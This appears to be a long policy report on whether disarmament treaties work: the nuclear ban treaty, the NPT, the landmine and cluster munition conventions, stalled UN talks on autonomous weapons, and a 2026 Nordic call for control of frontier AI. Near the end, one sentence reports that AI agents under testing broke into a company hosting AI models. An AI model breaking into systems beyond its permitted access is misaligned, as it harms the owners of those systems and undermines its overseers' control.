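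The evidence on finance is somewhat better, although the treaty does not explicitly ban investment in nuclear weapons. Norwegian People's Aid reads the clause on assistance as prohibiting loans earmarked for the weapons and significant shareholdings in the companies that make them, but not ordinary share purchases. The campaign groups Pax and ICAN counted 260 banks, pension funds and other institutions with significant financial ties to 24 producers between January 2022 and August 2024, down from 287 in their previous report. The number has fallen every year since the treaty took effect.

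The number of investors fell by about 9 per cent. This does not show that the producers had less money or paid more to borrow, and governments are spending much more on the weapons. In December 2025 the European Commission approved rules that let funds count investments in defence companies, including those involved in nuclear weapons, as meeting environmental and social standards.

In its 2016 paper, the United States warned that a ban could make it harder for allies to take part in nuclear planning, which suggests that Washington took the treaty seriously. Norway's main trade union confederation voted in 2022 to work for membership, and Japan's government has faced strong pressure at home to observe the treaty's meetings. Australia planned to send the deputy speaker of its lower house to observe the 2026 conference, according to the campaigner's newsletter *核兵器の禁止から廃絶へ* (Kawasaki, 2026).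 None of this has led an ally to leave nuclear planning or return the American weapons on its territory.

Critics also object that the treaty puts pressure only on democracies. Campaigners can lobby the Dutch parliament or a Norwegian pension fund, but they have no such access in Russia, China or North Korea. The treaty could leave Western allies less secure if they gave up nuclear protection while their rivals kept their weapons. Where the treaty has had any visible political effect, it has mostly been in democracies.

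Kazakhstan's obligations under the treaty could get in the way of Russia, an authoritarian nuclear power that leases a test range there. Russia fired a long-range missile into the range in April 2024, and Norwegian People's Aid judged that Kazakhstan had broken the treaty by allowing the test. Russia does not appear to have used the range for such a test in 2025, and it has been building an alternative on its own territory. Nobody has shown that the treaty caused either change.

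### Did it damage the NPT?

Opponents feared that the TPNW would rival the NPT, dividing its members and giving states an excuse to abandon it. No state has left the NPT for the TPNW, and every TPNW party remains bound by the NPT.

NPT members failed to agree at their last three review conferences, in 2015, 2022 and 2026. The 2015 failure came before the ban treaty existed and was mainly over a proposed zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East. In 2022 Russia objected to passages on a Ukrainian nuclear power station its forces had occupied. The 2026 conference failed over disputes among a handful of states, including Iran and the United States, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026).

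The TPNW does not seem to have been a major obstacle that year. The United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* notes that the fourth revised draft still referred to it, although IPS (2026) reported that delegates seldom mentioned it. The treaty may have worsened relations between nuclear and non-nuclear states in less visible ways, but the resentment behind it came largely from the nuclear powers' slow progress on the disarmament promised in the NPT.

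### The first Review Conference

The treaty's members held their first review conference in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026, with Xolisa Mabhongo of South Africa presiding. They adopted a political declaration and nine decisions by consensus, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). In the declaration, they rejected "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence", as quoted in Jiji Press's *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026). They could agree on this more easily because the states that rely on deterrence were not members.

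In *Our Responsibility to Do More to Address the Disarmament Deficit* (Arms Control Association, 2026), Libby Flatoff told the delegates that the treaty had reinforced norms against nuclear threats, use and testing but had not put adequate pressure on nuclear-armed states. She urged members to press the United States, Russia and China for serious proposals to cap and reduce their arsenals, and to call on the major nuclear-armed states to freeze the size of their forces.

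The most practical result was an agreement to create an international mechanism to help victims of nuclear weapons. Article 6 requires each member to assist people under its jurisdiction who were harmed by nuclear use or testing, and to work to clean up contaminated land. This puts the first duty on countries such as Kazakhstan, where the Soviet Union tested bombs, and Kiribati, where Britain and the United States did. This can look unfair to the victims' own governments, but a treaty cannot make states that have not joined pay. Article 7 requires other members to help if they can, and Article 6 leaves affected countries and people free to seek compensation elsewhere.

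Members put off deciding how to pay for long-term help for victims. Kazakhstan and Kiribati, which led the work on victims, had called a trust fund "an urgent matter" before the March 2025 meeting. At that meeting, members asked the two states for another report and aimed to set up the fund at the Review Conference if feasible, but they deferred it again at the conference. None of the states with the largest test programmes is a member, and neither are most of the rich countries that usually pay for such funds.

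Helping victims has wider support than the treaty. Kazakhstan and Kiribati led a resolution on the subject, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024 by 174 votes to 4, with 6 abstentions. Many NATO members that oppose the TPNW voted in favour. Britain, France, Russia and North Korea voted against, and the United States and China abstained.

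## Have these treaties changed what armed states do, and have they lasted?

The NPT and the conventions on mines and cluster munitions all have members that owned the weapon or could have built it, so their effects should be easier to find than those of the TPNW. Most members have done what they promised, but it is much harder to establish how many would have done so without a treaty.

### The selection problem

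States choose which treaties to join. A government that does not want nuclear weapons gives up little by joining the NPT and gains access to civil nuclear technology and a better reputation, while one that wants the weapons has good reason to stay out.

Suppose 20 of 100 states want the bomb and a treaty has no effect on any of them. If 75 of the other 80 join but only 5 of the 20 do, about 6 per cent of members and 75 per cent of non-members will seek the bomb. The treaty will look highly effective even though it has not changed what any state does.

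*Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, an essay from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes several kinds of NPT member. Some never wanted the bomb. Others did, but joined under pressure from allies or to get the technology, and then found that inspections and the threat of sanctions made a weapons programme too risky. In other cases, a new government that wants the bomb may inherit its predecessor's membership and find that leaving would reveal its plans. The treaty restrains only states that want the bomb, and those states have good reason to hide that they want it.

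South Africa shows how hard the cases are to classify. It dismantled its six nuclear weapons before joining the NPT in 1991, and has complied since. Membership did not make it disarm, although the wish to join may have been part of the reason.

### A statistical test of the NPT

The ideal test of the NPT would rerun history without it or assign membership at random. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu's *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), which CSIS describes, tries to get closer to this by comparing country-years, such as Brazil in 1980. It estimates how likely each country was to have ratified the treaty, given what was known about that country, then pairs country-years inside the treaty with very similar ones outside it. If the pairs are well matched, a difference in behaviour should come from membership rather than from the kind of state that joins.

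In the matched sample, a country outside the NPT had an estimated 6.65 per cent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 1.14 per cent for a member. Membership also made a state less likely to acquire the bomb.

Matching can correct only for differences that researchers can measure. The most important difference is probably whether a government wants nuclear weapons, and governments hide this. Fuhrmann and Lupu acknowledge the problem, but their checks suggest that an unmeasured factor would need to have quite a large effect to reverse the finding. Few countries have built nuclear weapons, and historians disagree about when some secret programmes began and ended, so recoding a handful of cases can also change a result. Of 13 statistical studies that Fuhrmann and Lupu reviewed, six linked the NPT with less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant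 relationship.

CSIS calls the matched comparison the most credible statistical answer so far, but warns that the question may have no definite answer. The NPT probably restrained some states, but the exact size of the effect is much less certain.

Only North Korea left the NPT in its first fifty years, and no country managed to build nuclear weapons while under the treaty and its inspections, according to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*. North Korea complicates the second claim because it secretly separated plutonium while still a member. It announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

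The treaty did not stop the states that refused to join. India, Israel and Pakistan all stayed outside and built nuclear weapons.

### What members of the mine and cluster munition conventions did

Nobody seems to have published a comparable matched study of the two humanitarian conventions. The best figures come from *Landmine Monitor* and *Cluster Munition Monitor*, yearly reports by the campaigns that pressed for the bans. The campaigns have an interest in the treaties' success, but their reports also record members' violations.

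| | Mine Ban Convention | Convention on Cluster Munitions |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 162 (November 2026) | 112 (September 2025) |
| Stocks that members have destroyed | Over 55 million mines | 1.49 million munitions, with 179 million submunitions |
| Members that missed their deadline and still hold stocks | Greece and Ukraine | None |
| Outside states that make the weapon or have not ruled it out | 12 | 17 |
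| Use by member governments | Ukraine; Thailand has accused Cambodia, which denies it | None |
| Recorded casualties in 2025 | 6,929, including victims of other explosive remnants | 1,063 |

The destroyed stocks are the best evidence that the conventions changed what armed states do. Landmine Monitor (2025) counts 94 members that have finished destroying their mines. Armies might have scrapped some of the older ones anyway. But Finland had kept only about 12,000 mines for training, and Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026) reports that Finland and Poland, which have now left the convention, plan to produce millions. They would have less need for new mines if they still had their old stocks.

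All members of the cluster munitions convention that had stockpiles had destroyed them by 2023, and no member has used the weapon since the convention's adoption, according to JURIST's *Human Rights Watch calls on nations to strengthen cluster munitions ban*. Many of these states would never have used it anyway. Britain is a better test of the convention's effect, because it fired cluster munitions in Iraq in 2003 and has since fought in Libya, Iraq and Syria without them.

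Clearing land has gone more slowly. By 2026, 32 members had cleared every known minefield, including Croatia, which finished that year (Global Rift, *The Ottawa Treaty at 29*, 2026). Landmine Monitor found that another 32 still had clearance deadlines in 2025, and that 26 of those had been working for at least 20 years. Members had hoped to finish everywhere by 2025. Deadline extensions made it easier for heavily mined countries to join in 1997, but they have also allowed the work to continue for decades.

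Teams cleared more land of cluster munitions in 2025 than in any earlier year, according to *New reports deadly legacy of cluster munitions* (2026) from MAG, a charity that clears explosives.

### What the outsiders did

Supporters of both bans expected stigma to restrain states that never joined. Four of the most important outsiders have behaved quite differently from one another:

| | Anti-personnel mines | Cluster munitions |
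|---|---|---|
| United States | Not on the list of producers, but sent mines to Ukraine in 2024 | On the list; sent them to Ukraine in 2023 and 2024, and is buying more from Israel |
| Russia | Produces them and uses them extensively in Ukraine | On the list; uses them in Ukraine |
| China | On the list, but not known to be producing them | On the list |
| India | Appears to be producing them | On the list |

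The lists, from Landmine Monitor and Cluster Munition Monitor (2025), include some states only because they have not promised to give up production, so they provide little evidence of how many weapons China or India makes each year.

American policy on mines is weaker evidence of stigma than it once seemed. The United States stopped exporting mines in 1992 and avoided large-scale use for decades. But the export ban came five years before the treaty, so the treaty cannot have caused it, and later policy depended heavily on who was president. Barack Obama restricted their use to Korea in 2014, Donald Trump lifted that limit in 2020, and Joe Biden restored it in 2022. Biden then approved two shipments of mines to Ukraine in late 2024.

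The United States has also paid for much of the clearance work, and in 2024 it was one of the three largest donors for mine clearance and aid to victims, alongside Germany and the European Union. Treaty members' progress has therefore depended partly on a government outside the treaty. The US freeze on foreign aid in February 2025 disrupted the clearance of cluster munitions in Southeast Asia, and later cuts reduced capacity in Afghanistan, Iraq and South Sudan (Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions Ban Treaty Under Pressure* (2026)).

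Global Rift argues that the ban made mines shameful and that even the large holdouts mostly avoided using them for years. That may be right, but those states also fought few wars that required long defensive lines. Russia fought such a war from 2022 and laid mines on a very large scale. In 2023 it became the first country to vote against the General Assembly's annual resolution supporting the mine ban (Landmine Monitor, 2024).

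### Casualties

Before the ban, casualties were usually estimated at 26,000 a year. Recorded casualties fell below 3,500 in 2013 but have since about doubled. The 26,000 figure was a rough estimate of all victims, whereas the later ones count only documented cases, so the fall was probably smaller than it looks.

The 2025 total of 6,929 casualties was 10 per cent higher than in 2024 and the highest since 2020, according to MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026). About 84 per cent were civilians. Half were in Myanmar (1,891) and Syria (1,602), neither of which belongs to the convention. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) says that new use, production and acquisition of mines contributed to the 2025 total. This fits Myanmar, where the army and its opponents both lay mines. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports that a Monitor researcher blamed the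 increase in Syria mainly on people returning home to mined areas after the fall of the Assad government.

Total casualties are a poor measure of whether states obey the treaty, because many victims step on mines that soldiers laid before the ban or on improvised mines made by armed groups that treaties cannot easily bind. Improvised mines caused 2,077 casualties in 2024, more than any other type. Casualties from factory-made anti-personnel mines are a better indicator, since most of those mines come from states. There were 1,540 such casualties that year, three times as many as in 2020 and the most since 2011.

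Cluster munition casualties are much more clearly linked to new use. Of the 1,063 casualties in 2025, 946 came from attacks and 117 from duds left by earlier attacks, and at least 927 were in Ukraine (Mines Action Canada (2026)). The total was more than three times that of 2024. Neither Russia nor Ukraine has joined the convention.

### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

No state had left either convention until March 2025, when Lithuania left the cluster munitions convention. According to Cluster Munition Monitor (2025), this was the first withdrawal from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. Lithuania's government had argued that a country preparing to defend itself against Russia should not give up an effective weapon in advance.

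Five states then left the Mine Ban Convention. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice together in June 2025, Finland in July and Poland in August. The withdrawals took effect six months after notice, on 27 December 2025 for the Baltic states, 10 January 2026 for Finland and 20 February for Poland. All five border Russia and cited the security situation in their region as their reason for leaving. Finland said it had assessed its defence needs after Russia's invasion of Ukraine and remained committed to the convention's humanitarian aims (Counter-IED Report's *Clearing the Mines 2025 report reveals worst ever violations*).

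These states left the treaty lawfully, using its withdrawal procedure and giving notice in peacetime. Mark Hiznay, an editor of *Landmine Monitor*, objected that they had renounced their obligations "in a matter of months", while any mines they lay could take decades to clear (Landmine Monitor (2025)).

Ukraine's position is legally weaker. It announced on 29 June 2025 that it would withdraw from the landmine treaty (The Star, *Landmine casualties hit a four-year high*, 2025). But members cannot leave during a war, so withdrawing would not have freed Ukraine to use mines against Russia. Probably for that reason, it told the United Nations in July that it was suspending the treaty instead.

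The treaty has no provision for suspension, and Canada and the UN have said that it does not allow one. *Clearing the Mines 2025 report reveals worst ever violations* (2025) reports that the research group Mine Action Review considers both Ukraine's use of mines and its attempted suspension of the treaty grave breaches. Ukraine's foreign ministry argues that Russia's mass use of mines gives the aggressor an "asymmetric advantage", because only one side has promised not to use them. This is a serious argument, but it applies in any war between a member and a non-member, and the states that drafted the treaty rejected it when they banned the weapon under all circumstances.

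Ukraine was already in breach before the invasion because it had missed the June 2010 deadline for destroying its stockpile of mines, some of which it still holds.

### Cluster munitions for Ukraine

Between July 2023 and October 2024, the United States announced at least seven transfers of cluster munitions to Ukraine. Biden explained the first by saying that Ukraine was running out of ammunition. The Convention on Cluster Munitions did not prohibit the transfers, because neither country belongs to it. Britain and Canada, which as members must discourage other states from using these weapons, restated their opposition in July 2023, but the shipments continued.

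The trade in cluster munitions has since grown. Israel announced in 2020 that its last known manufacturer had stopped making them (The National, *Wars in Ukraine and Middle East fuel casualties from cluster munitions*, 2026). In September 2025 it signed a three-year contract to make them for the United States (Handicap International, *Streubomben Monitor 2026 Major Findings*, 2026). There is also evidence that North Korea has supplied them to Russia. In August 2026 the State Department told Congress of a planned delivery of nearly 50,000 more American-made cluster munitions.

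These decisions weaken the claim that stigma restrains outsiders. In 2023 the Biden administration felt obliged to explain its decision, which Finnemore and Sikkink would count as evidence that a norm exists, but it sent the weapons anyway.

### The NPT Review Conference of 2026

The NPT's members meet about every five years to review the treaty, and they adopt a final document only by consensus. On 22 May 2026, after four weeks of meetings in New York, the conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, announced that members could not reach consensus on an eight-page draft. He did not submit the draft for a decision, so no state formally blocked it.

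There were disagreements over several sections, but Viet said "a very important reason" for the failure was a sentence stating that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Diplomats told the Arms Control Association that the United States insisted on language faulting Iran and that Iran refused it. Iran also objected because the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities, which were under international inspection.

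The dispute had begun on the first day, when the United States led a long objection to Iran's nomination as one of 35 largely ceremonial vice-presidents. Many other states wanted the document to express concern that the IAEA's governing board had found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement. Iran and its supporters replied that two nuclear-armed states had attacked a state without nuclear weapons. The war in Ukraine and the danger to nuclear power stations there also divided the conference.

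Viet called a third failure in a row to agree on a final document "disastrous for this regime". But a final document is a political statement, and the NPT's obligations continue without one. Members also expressed general support for the treaty throughout the conference.

The attacks on Iran may damage the treaty more than the missing document does. A government without nuclear weapons accepts inspections partly in the hope that openness will make it safer. Some may now conclude that inspected facilities are easier to bomb. Others may conclude that a state in breach of its inspection agreement risks an attack, which would give them more reason to comply with the treaty. It is too early to know which conclusion more governments have drawn.

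### Two readings of the same record

On a pessimistic reading, the norms are failing where security is worst. All six NATO members with land borders with Russia belonged to the Mine Ban Convention at the start of 2025, but five have since left, leaving only Norway. Ukraine, the member fighting the largest war, uses mines despite its promise not to. The convention bans mines "under any circumstances", so its hardest test is a serious threat of invasion, and nearly every member in that part of Europe has either broken the ban or left.

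The case for optimism is that 162 states remain in the mine ban treaty. Only five, about 3 per cent of the membership, have left, and Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga joined recently. Lebanon's decision is the strongest evidence, because the country has fought repeated wars with Israel and could have claimed the same need for mines as Finland. Only Lithuania has left the cluster munitions convention, and Vanuatu joined a few months later (Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions States Should Uphold Ban Treaty* (2025)).

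Both readings are based on facts, and the total number of members does little to show which is right. Most of the 162 have no enemy likely to invade. Costa Rica, which has no army, would not lay mines even without a treaty. This is the selection problem again, because states that face little danger give up almost nothing by keeping the promise.

The pessimists have the better argument about the mine treaty in countries bordering Russia. It is too early to extend their conclusion to the rest of the world, where few members have faced a comparable test, or to the NPT, which no member has left over its failed conferences.

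### What would tell the readings apart

The most useful data would cover only members under serious military threat. Researchers could define the threat in advance, for example as a recent war or a hostile neighbour with a much larger army, and then count how many of these members left, cheated or complied. Norway and Lebanon would be evidence that the treaties hold under threat, while Ukraine and the five departing states would be evidence against it. Thailand and Cambodia, which fought on their border in 2025, would also belong in the sample. If most threatened members had kept their promises, the European exits would look like an exception.

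It will also matter whether the five states that left the treaty store mines for an emergency or lay them along their borders in peacetime. If they rejoin once the threat from Russia recedes, and Ukraine destroys its stocks after the war, the norm will have weakened under pressure and then recovered. Further withdrawals by countries far from Russia would suggest that it was weakening more generally, as would more votes against the annual General Assembly resolution, especially from states that used to abstain.

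To tell whether the treaties have changed what states outside them do, researchers would need yearly figures on production and stocks. Russia, China and India do not publish these, so their output could rise or fall unnoticed.

Inspection records would show more about whether the NPT still restrains its members than the outcome of a conference would. A government considering the bomb would probably restrict inspectors, or start enriching uranium without a convincing civilian purpose, well before announcing its withdrawal. If more non-nuclear members begin to do this, the treaty is becoming less effective at restraining them. If they go on accepting inspections after three failed conferences, the failures probably reflect quarrels among a few governments more than a general wish to build nuclear weapons.

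## Why has the same method not yet produced a treaty on autonomous weapons?

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons, although most of its members wanted one. Canada in 1996 and Norway in 2006 responded to similar failures by inviting governments to talks outside the CCW. No government appears to have done so for autonomous weapons by early December 2026.

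*A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a briefing from the International Committee of the Red Cross, defines autonomous weapons as those that select and apply force to targets without human intervention. A person switches the weapon on, but its sensors and software determine when and where it strikes, so the user probably will not know who or what it will hit. A drone is autonomous in this sense if software picks the target, but not if a pilot picks it over a video link. Some older weapons also fit the definition, such as ship defences that automatically shoot down incoming missiles.

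### Thirteen years in Geneva

CCW members agreed in 2013 to discuss these weapons. They held informal meetings from 2014 and set up a group of government experts that first met in 2017. In 2019 they endorsed eleven guiding principles, including that the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons and that humans remain responsible for using them. The principles are not binding, and the 2021 Review Conference agreed only to continue discussions.

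In 2023 the members told the experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", as Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) records. The group could therefore draft rules but could not decide whether they would be binding. Its Dutch chair produced a "rolling text" and revised it from session to session. Under this draft, states would not use weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war, for example because they cannot tell soldiers from civilians. States would also limit the targets, area and running time of other autonomous weapons so that people kept enough control over them.

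Human Rights Watch (2026) wanted to preserve the draft's provisions on accountability and on making the weapons predictable and traceable. It also wanted a ban on systems that target people, which the draft lacked, but was willing to leave that for negotiations. In September 2025, Brazil told the group on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiating. A year later, more than 70 states agreed, including 66 CCW members, according to the campaign Stop Killer Robots (2026).

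The experts' chair told a United Nations committee that they had adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) called the agreed definition a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. But according to *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026), American and Russian delegates had deleted or weakened widely supported provisions. Magnus Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and his reports are the most detailed public account of the talks.

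The General Assembly cannot give the CCW orders, but it has voted on the subject every year since 2023. These are the votes in its First Committee:

| Year | For | Against | Abstentions | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | A UN report on states' views |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Consultations in New York, open to all states |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Finish the draft elements "with a view to future negotiation" |
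| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | "Advance to negotiations on an instrument" in the CCW |

The United States voted for the first two resolutions and against the last two. In 2026 only Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel also voted no (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Support for a treaty is weaker than the size of the majority suggests, because the resolution did not specify a binding instrument and left the talks in a forum where any member could still block them.

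### The Review Conference

Seven states campaigned hardest for binding rules: Brazil, Mexico and Panama from Latin America, Austria, Belgium and Ireland from Europe, and New Zealand. Austria, Ireland and Mexico already had experience from the core groups behind the treaties on mines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons. In October the seven states proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, with a draft protocol ready that year. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was due to chair the relevant committee, then suggested a slower schedule of 15 days a year, with a draft by 2028.

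Halfway through the conference, a Stop Killer Robots headline read *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Løvold's figure of 130 includes all countries that have ever signalled support for a treaty.

Russia objected to the agenda on the first day. *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (Arete News, 2026) described this as a dispute over observers' rights. In *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026), Tariq Rauf, a former International Atomic Energy Agency official, said the dispute was over the European Union's right to speak. The conference never formally adopted its agenda or rules of procedure, so delegates spent the week in informal meetings.

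The United States proposed five more years of discussion on optional guidelines, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). Several American allies were also reluctant. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Politico report in which two EU diplomats named Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel as opponents of binding rules. France wanted a document with both binding and non-binding parts, and Germany wanted an "international instrument" instead of a protocol.

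Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposed mandate weakened from one version to the next:

| Time | Proposed mandate |
|---|---|
| Start of the week | Negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; a "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
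| Friday night | Negotiate a protocol, then an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate" replaces "negotiate"; "prohibitions and restrictions" disappears |

The 2:00 version no longer included a promise of a treaty, but Russia still rejected the word "negotiate". The head of its delegation reportedly said that Moscow had not authorised him to agree to any negotiations. At 4:30 the delegates announced a deal. The experts will "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. Members will also have to decide by consensus whether it is a binding protocol or a set of voluntary guidelines.

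Accounts of the American role differ. Løvold groups the United States with Russia and writes that both got what they wanted. But *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of a Guardian report, says diplomats told the newspaper that Russia was filibustering while the Americans looked for a text everyone could accept. Both accounts may be right, since a compromise without binding rules suited Washington. Because Russia did the obstructing, the United States never had to show whether it would have blocked a negotiating mandate alone.

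### Why nobody had left by early December

Two weeks is a short time compared with 1996, when Canada waited five months after the CCW talks on mines before inviting governments to sign a treaty. Norway was quicker in 2006 because it had prepared its initiative before the CCW conference ended. In September 2026, by contrast, ministers at a New York forum co-sponsored by six governments were still calling for negotiations inside the CCW, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) and related notices on the same page. The institute, which campaigns against autonomous weapons, also co-sponsored the forum.

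The deal also gave governments a reason to wait. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria softened their positions in the last hours because they feared leaving with nothing. After accepting a two-year mandate on Saturday morning, they could not easily have announced rival talks the same day. In 2006, by contrast, Mexico had dissociated itself from the CCW's decision, and Norway had never committed itself to the forum.

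Observers and diplomats have also suggested deeper reasons. The most obvious is the war in Europe, which has already led five states to give up the ban on landmines. The war helps explain Russia's refusal and perhaps the caution of Britain, France and Germany. But Ukraine, the country with the most at stake, was among the European states that supported or were open to a new protocol, according to Bot Mutiny's summary. Norway, which borders Russia, called for a strong mandate to negotiate prohibitions. The war is a weak explanation for the caution of the seven leading states, of which only Belgium belongs to NATO.

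Military value is a stronger reason. Deen cites a New York Times report that drones have made tanks and helicopters largely obsolete on the Ukrainian front. Most of these drones still have human pilots, but jamming can cut the link between pilot and drone, so armies have good reason to let software finish the attack. The Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026. Campaigners against mines could show defence ministries a study of 26 conflicts in which mines had never been decisive, and Norway had test results showing that cluster munitions worked less well than armies believed. Nobody has comparable evidence against autonomous weapons, and because the technology is still improving, armies do not yet know what they would be giving up.

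Disagreement over definitions was once a good excuse for delay, but the excuse has weakened since all the members accepted a common text in September. Some real differences remain. China has long favoured banning only a narrow class of autonomous weapons, including those that nobody can stop once they start, while Human Rights Watch wants to ban any that target people.

Checking compliance is a harder problem. The cluster munitions treaty relies on features that an inspector can count or weigh, such as the number of bomblets in a shell. Autonomy depends largely on software, and an army could add it to an existing drone with an update that didn't change the drone's exterior.

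Pro-treaty governments also want to keep the major powers in the talks. The same argument against leaving the CCW applied in 1996 and 2006, but these governments may have more to lose now. China stayed away from both the Ottawa and the Oslo meetings, but it has expressed support for, or openness to, a CCW protocol. If the talks moved to Vienna or Mexico City, it might not join them. However, China risks nothing by supporting a protocol in Geneva while Russia is certain to object.

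Finally, campaigners do not have many documented victims to cite. Before the mine ban, they could cite an estimated 26,000 casualties a year. In Sudan, drones caused 80 per cent of civilian deaths in 2026, according to UN figures reported by NPR, but humans controlled those drones. Activists say that drones able to strike on their own have been used in a few places, although ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, found no widespread deployment. Løvold cites reports of civilian deaths from autonomous weapons in Ukraine. The Future of Life Institute goes further and says that "slaughterbots" are already killing civilians and spreading to "bad actors".

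Deaths caused by autonomous weapons are difficult to prove. A clearance team can photograph an unexploded bomblet and identify the model, but investigators can seldom tell from the wreck of a drone whether a person or a program chose the target, and the army that launched it has no reason to say. A treaty does not strictly need victims, since CCW members banned blinding lasers in 1995, before any army had used them widely. But few armies thought they would need those lasers, and many expect to need autonomous weapons.

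The weapons' military value seems to explain most of the resistance in Geneva. It does not fully explain why the treaty's supporters stayed there. When mines and cluster munitions were banned, states that had these weapons also objected, and other governments went ahead without those states. A better explanation is that the supporters feared losing China and the American allies and thought the Geneva mandate might still produce a result.

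### The options now

Some supporters of a treaty would turn to the General Assembly, where no single state has a veto. The nuclear ban treaty came about this way. All 193 UN members could take part, including states outside the CCW such as Egypt, whose delegates shouted at the chair on the last day in Geneva over the exclusion of non-members. Supporters probably have enough votes. If 50 of the 163 governments that voted yes in October switched to no, the result would be 113 to 55, still just over two-thirds. But more than 50 might switch or abstain, because the resolution they supported kept the talks in the CCW. The First Committee normally meets in October, so the next regular chance for such a vote is in late 2027.

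A standalone process could start sooner, since it needs only a host and enough willing states. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the bans on cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, told the Guardian that states can negotiate a treaty within 15 months, which is how long the cluster munitions treaty took from the first Oslo meeting to the final text. The host could also limit full participation to governments that accepted the aim of binding rules, as Norway did. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, urged frustrated states to take the issue "to an assembly where their voices will be heard", which could mean the General Assembly or a new forum.

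Supporters of leaving the Geneva talks stress how fast the weapons could spread. Anna Hehir, also of the institute, told NPR that individuals and criminal groups can buy some autonomous weapons or build their own. This makes action urgent but weakens the case for a treaty without the main producers, since their exports would continue. A standalone treaty would do more if producers such as Turkey, South Korea and Britain joined, but all three resisted binding rules in Geneva.

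The governments that ran the conference make the case for staying. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) quotes a statement by Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, calling the mandate "a significant step forward". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement", though she conceded that some would see the glass as half empty. For the first time, all 128 members, including Russia and the United States, have agreed to produce an instrument of some kind, and the wording does not rule out a binding protocol. Any rules they agreed on would cover the armies most likely to use the weapons. But Løvold points out that even if the experts drafted a strong text, a single member could block its adoption as a protocol.

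Governments can pursue more than one of these options. Norway's talks on cluster munitions made some states with large stockpiles more flexible in the CCW, so a government that started preparing a conference now could use the prospect of it to press states at the CCW talks in Geneva.

Rauf says the states keenest on binding rules are increasingly prepared to leave the CCW if it remains blocked. He thinks a new Oslo process depends on what the next two years in Geneva produce and, if they produce little, on whether the pro-treaty majority has the political will to move. If the majority waited for the experts' report in late 2028 and then negotiated as fast as Norway did, it would have a treaty text in early 2030, more than two years later than the seven had proposed.

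## What have states without leading AI companies done about frontier AI?

On 21 September 2026, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, published "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" and invited other leaders to sign it. Støre had begun a similar effort in 2006, when he launched the cluster munitions talks as Norway's foreign minister. By early December 2026, governments of states without leading AI companies had also suggested a UN convention and signed a declaration with several of those companies, but nobody had begun to negotiate a treaty.

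### The Norway-Finland Call

The Call came after a summer of security incidents. In one, according to Aguirre's *Statement* (2026) for the Future of Life Institute, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download.

The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) asks companies to "develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", and to give evaluators enough access to assess the risks. It asks governments and regional organisations to "further develop and coordinate common standards", share reports of serious safety incidents, and ensure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. It also asks UN member states to build on existing bodies and "explore creating an international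 institution" that could "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

A promise to "explore" an institution commits a government to very little, and a leader could sign the Call without wanting a new institution. The word "mandatory" is stronger, but the Call addresses it to companies and does not specify who would enforce the tests or what would happen to a model that failed. It also sets no deadline and does not define a frontier model or a capability threshold.

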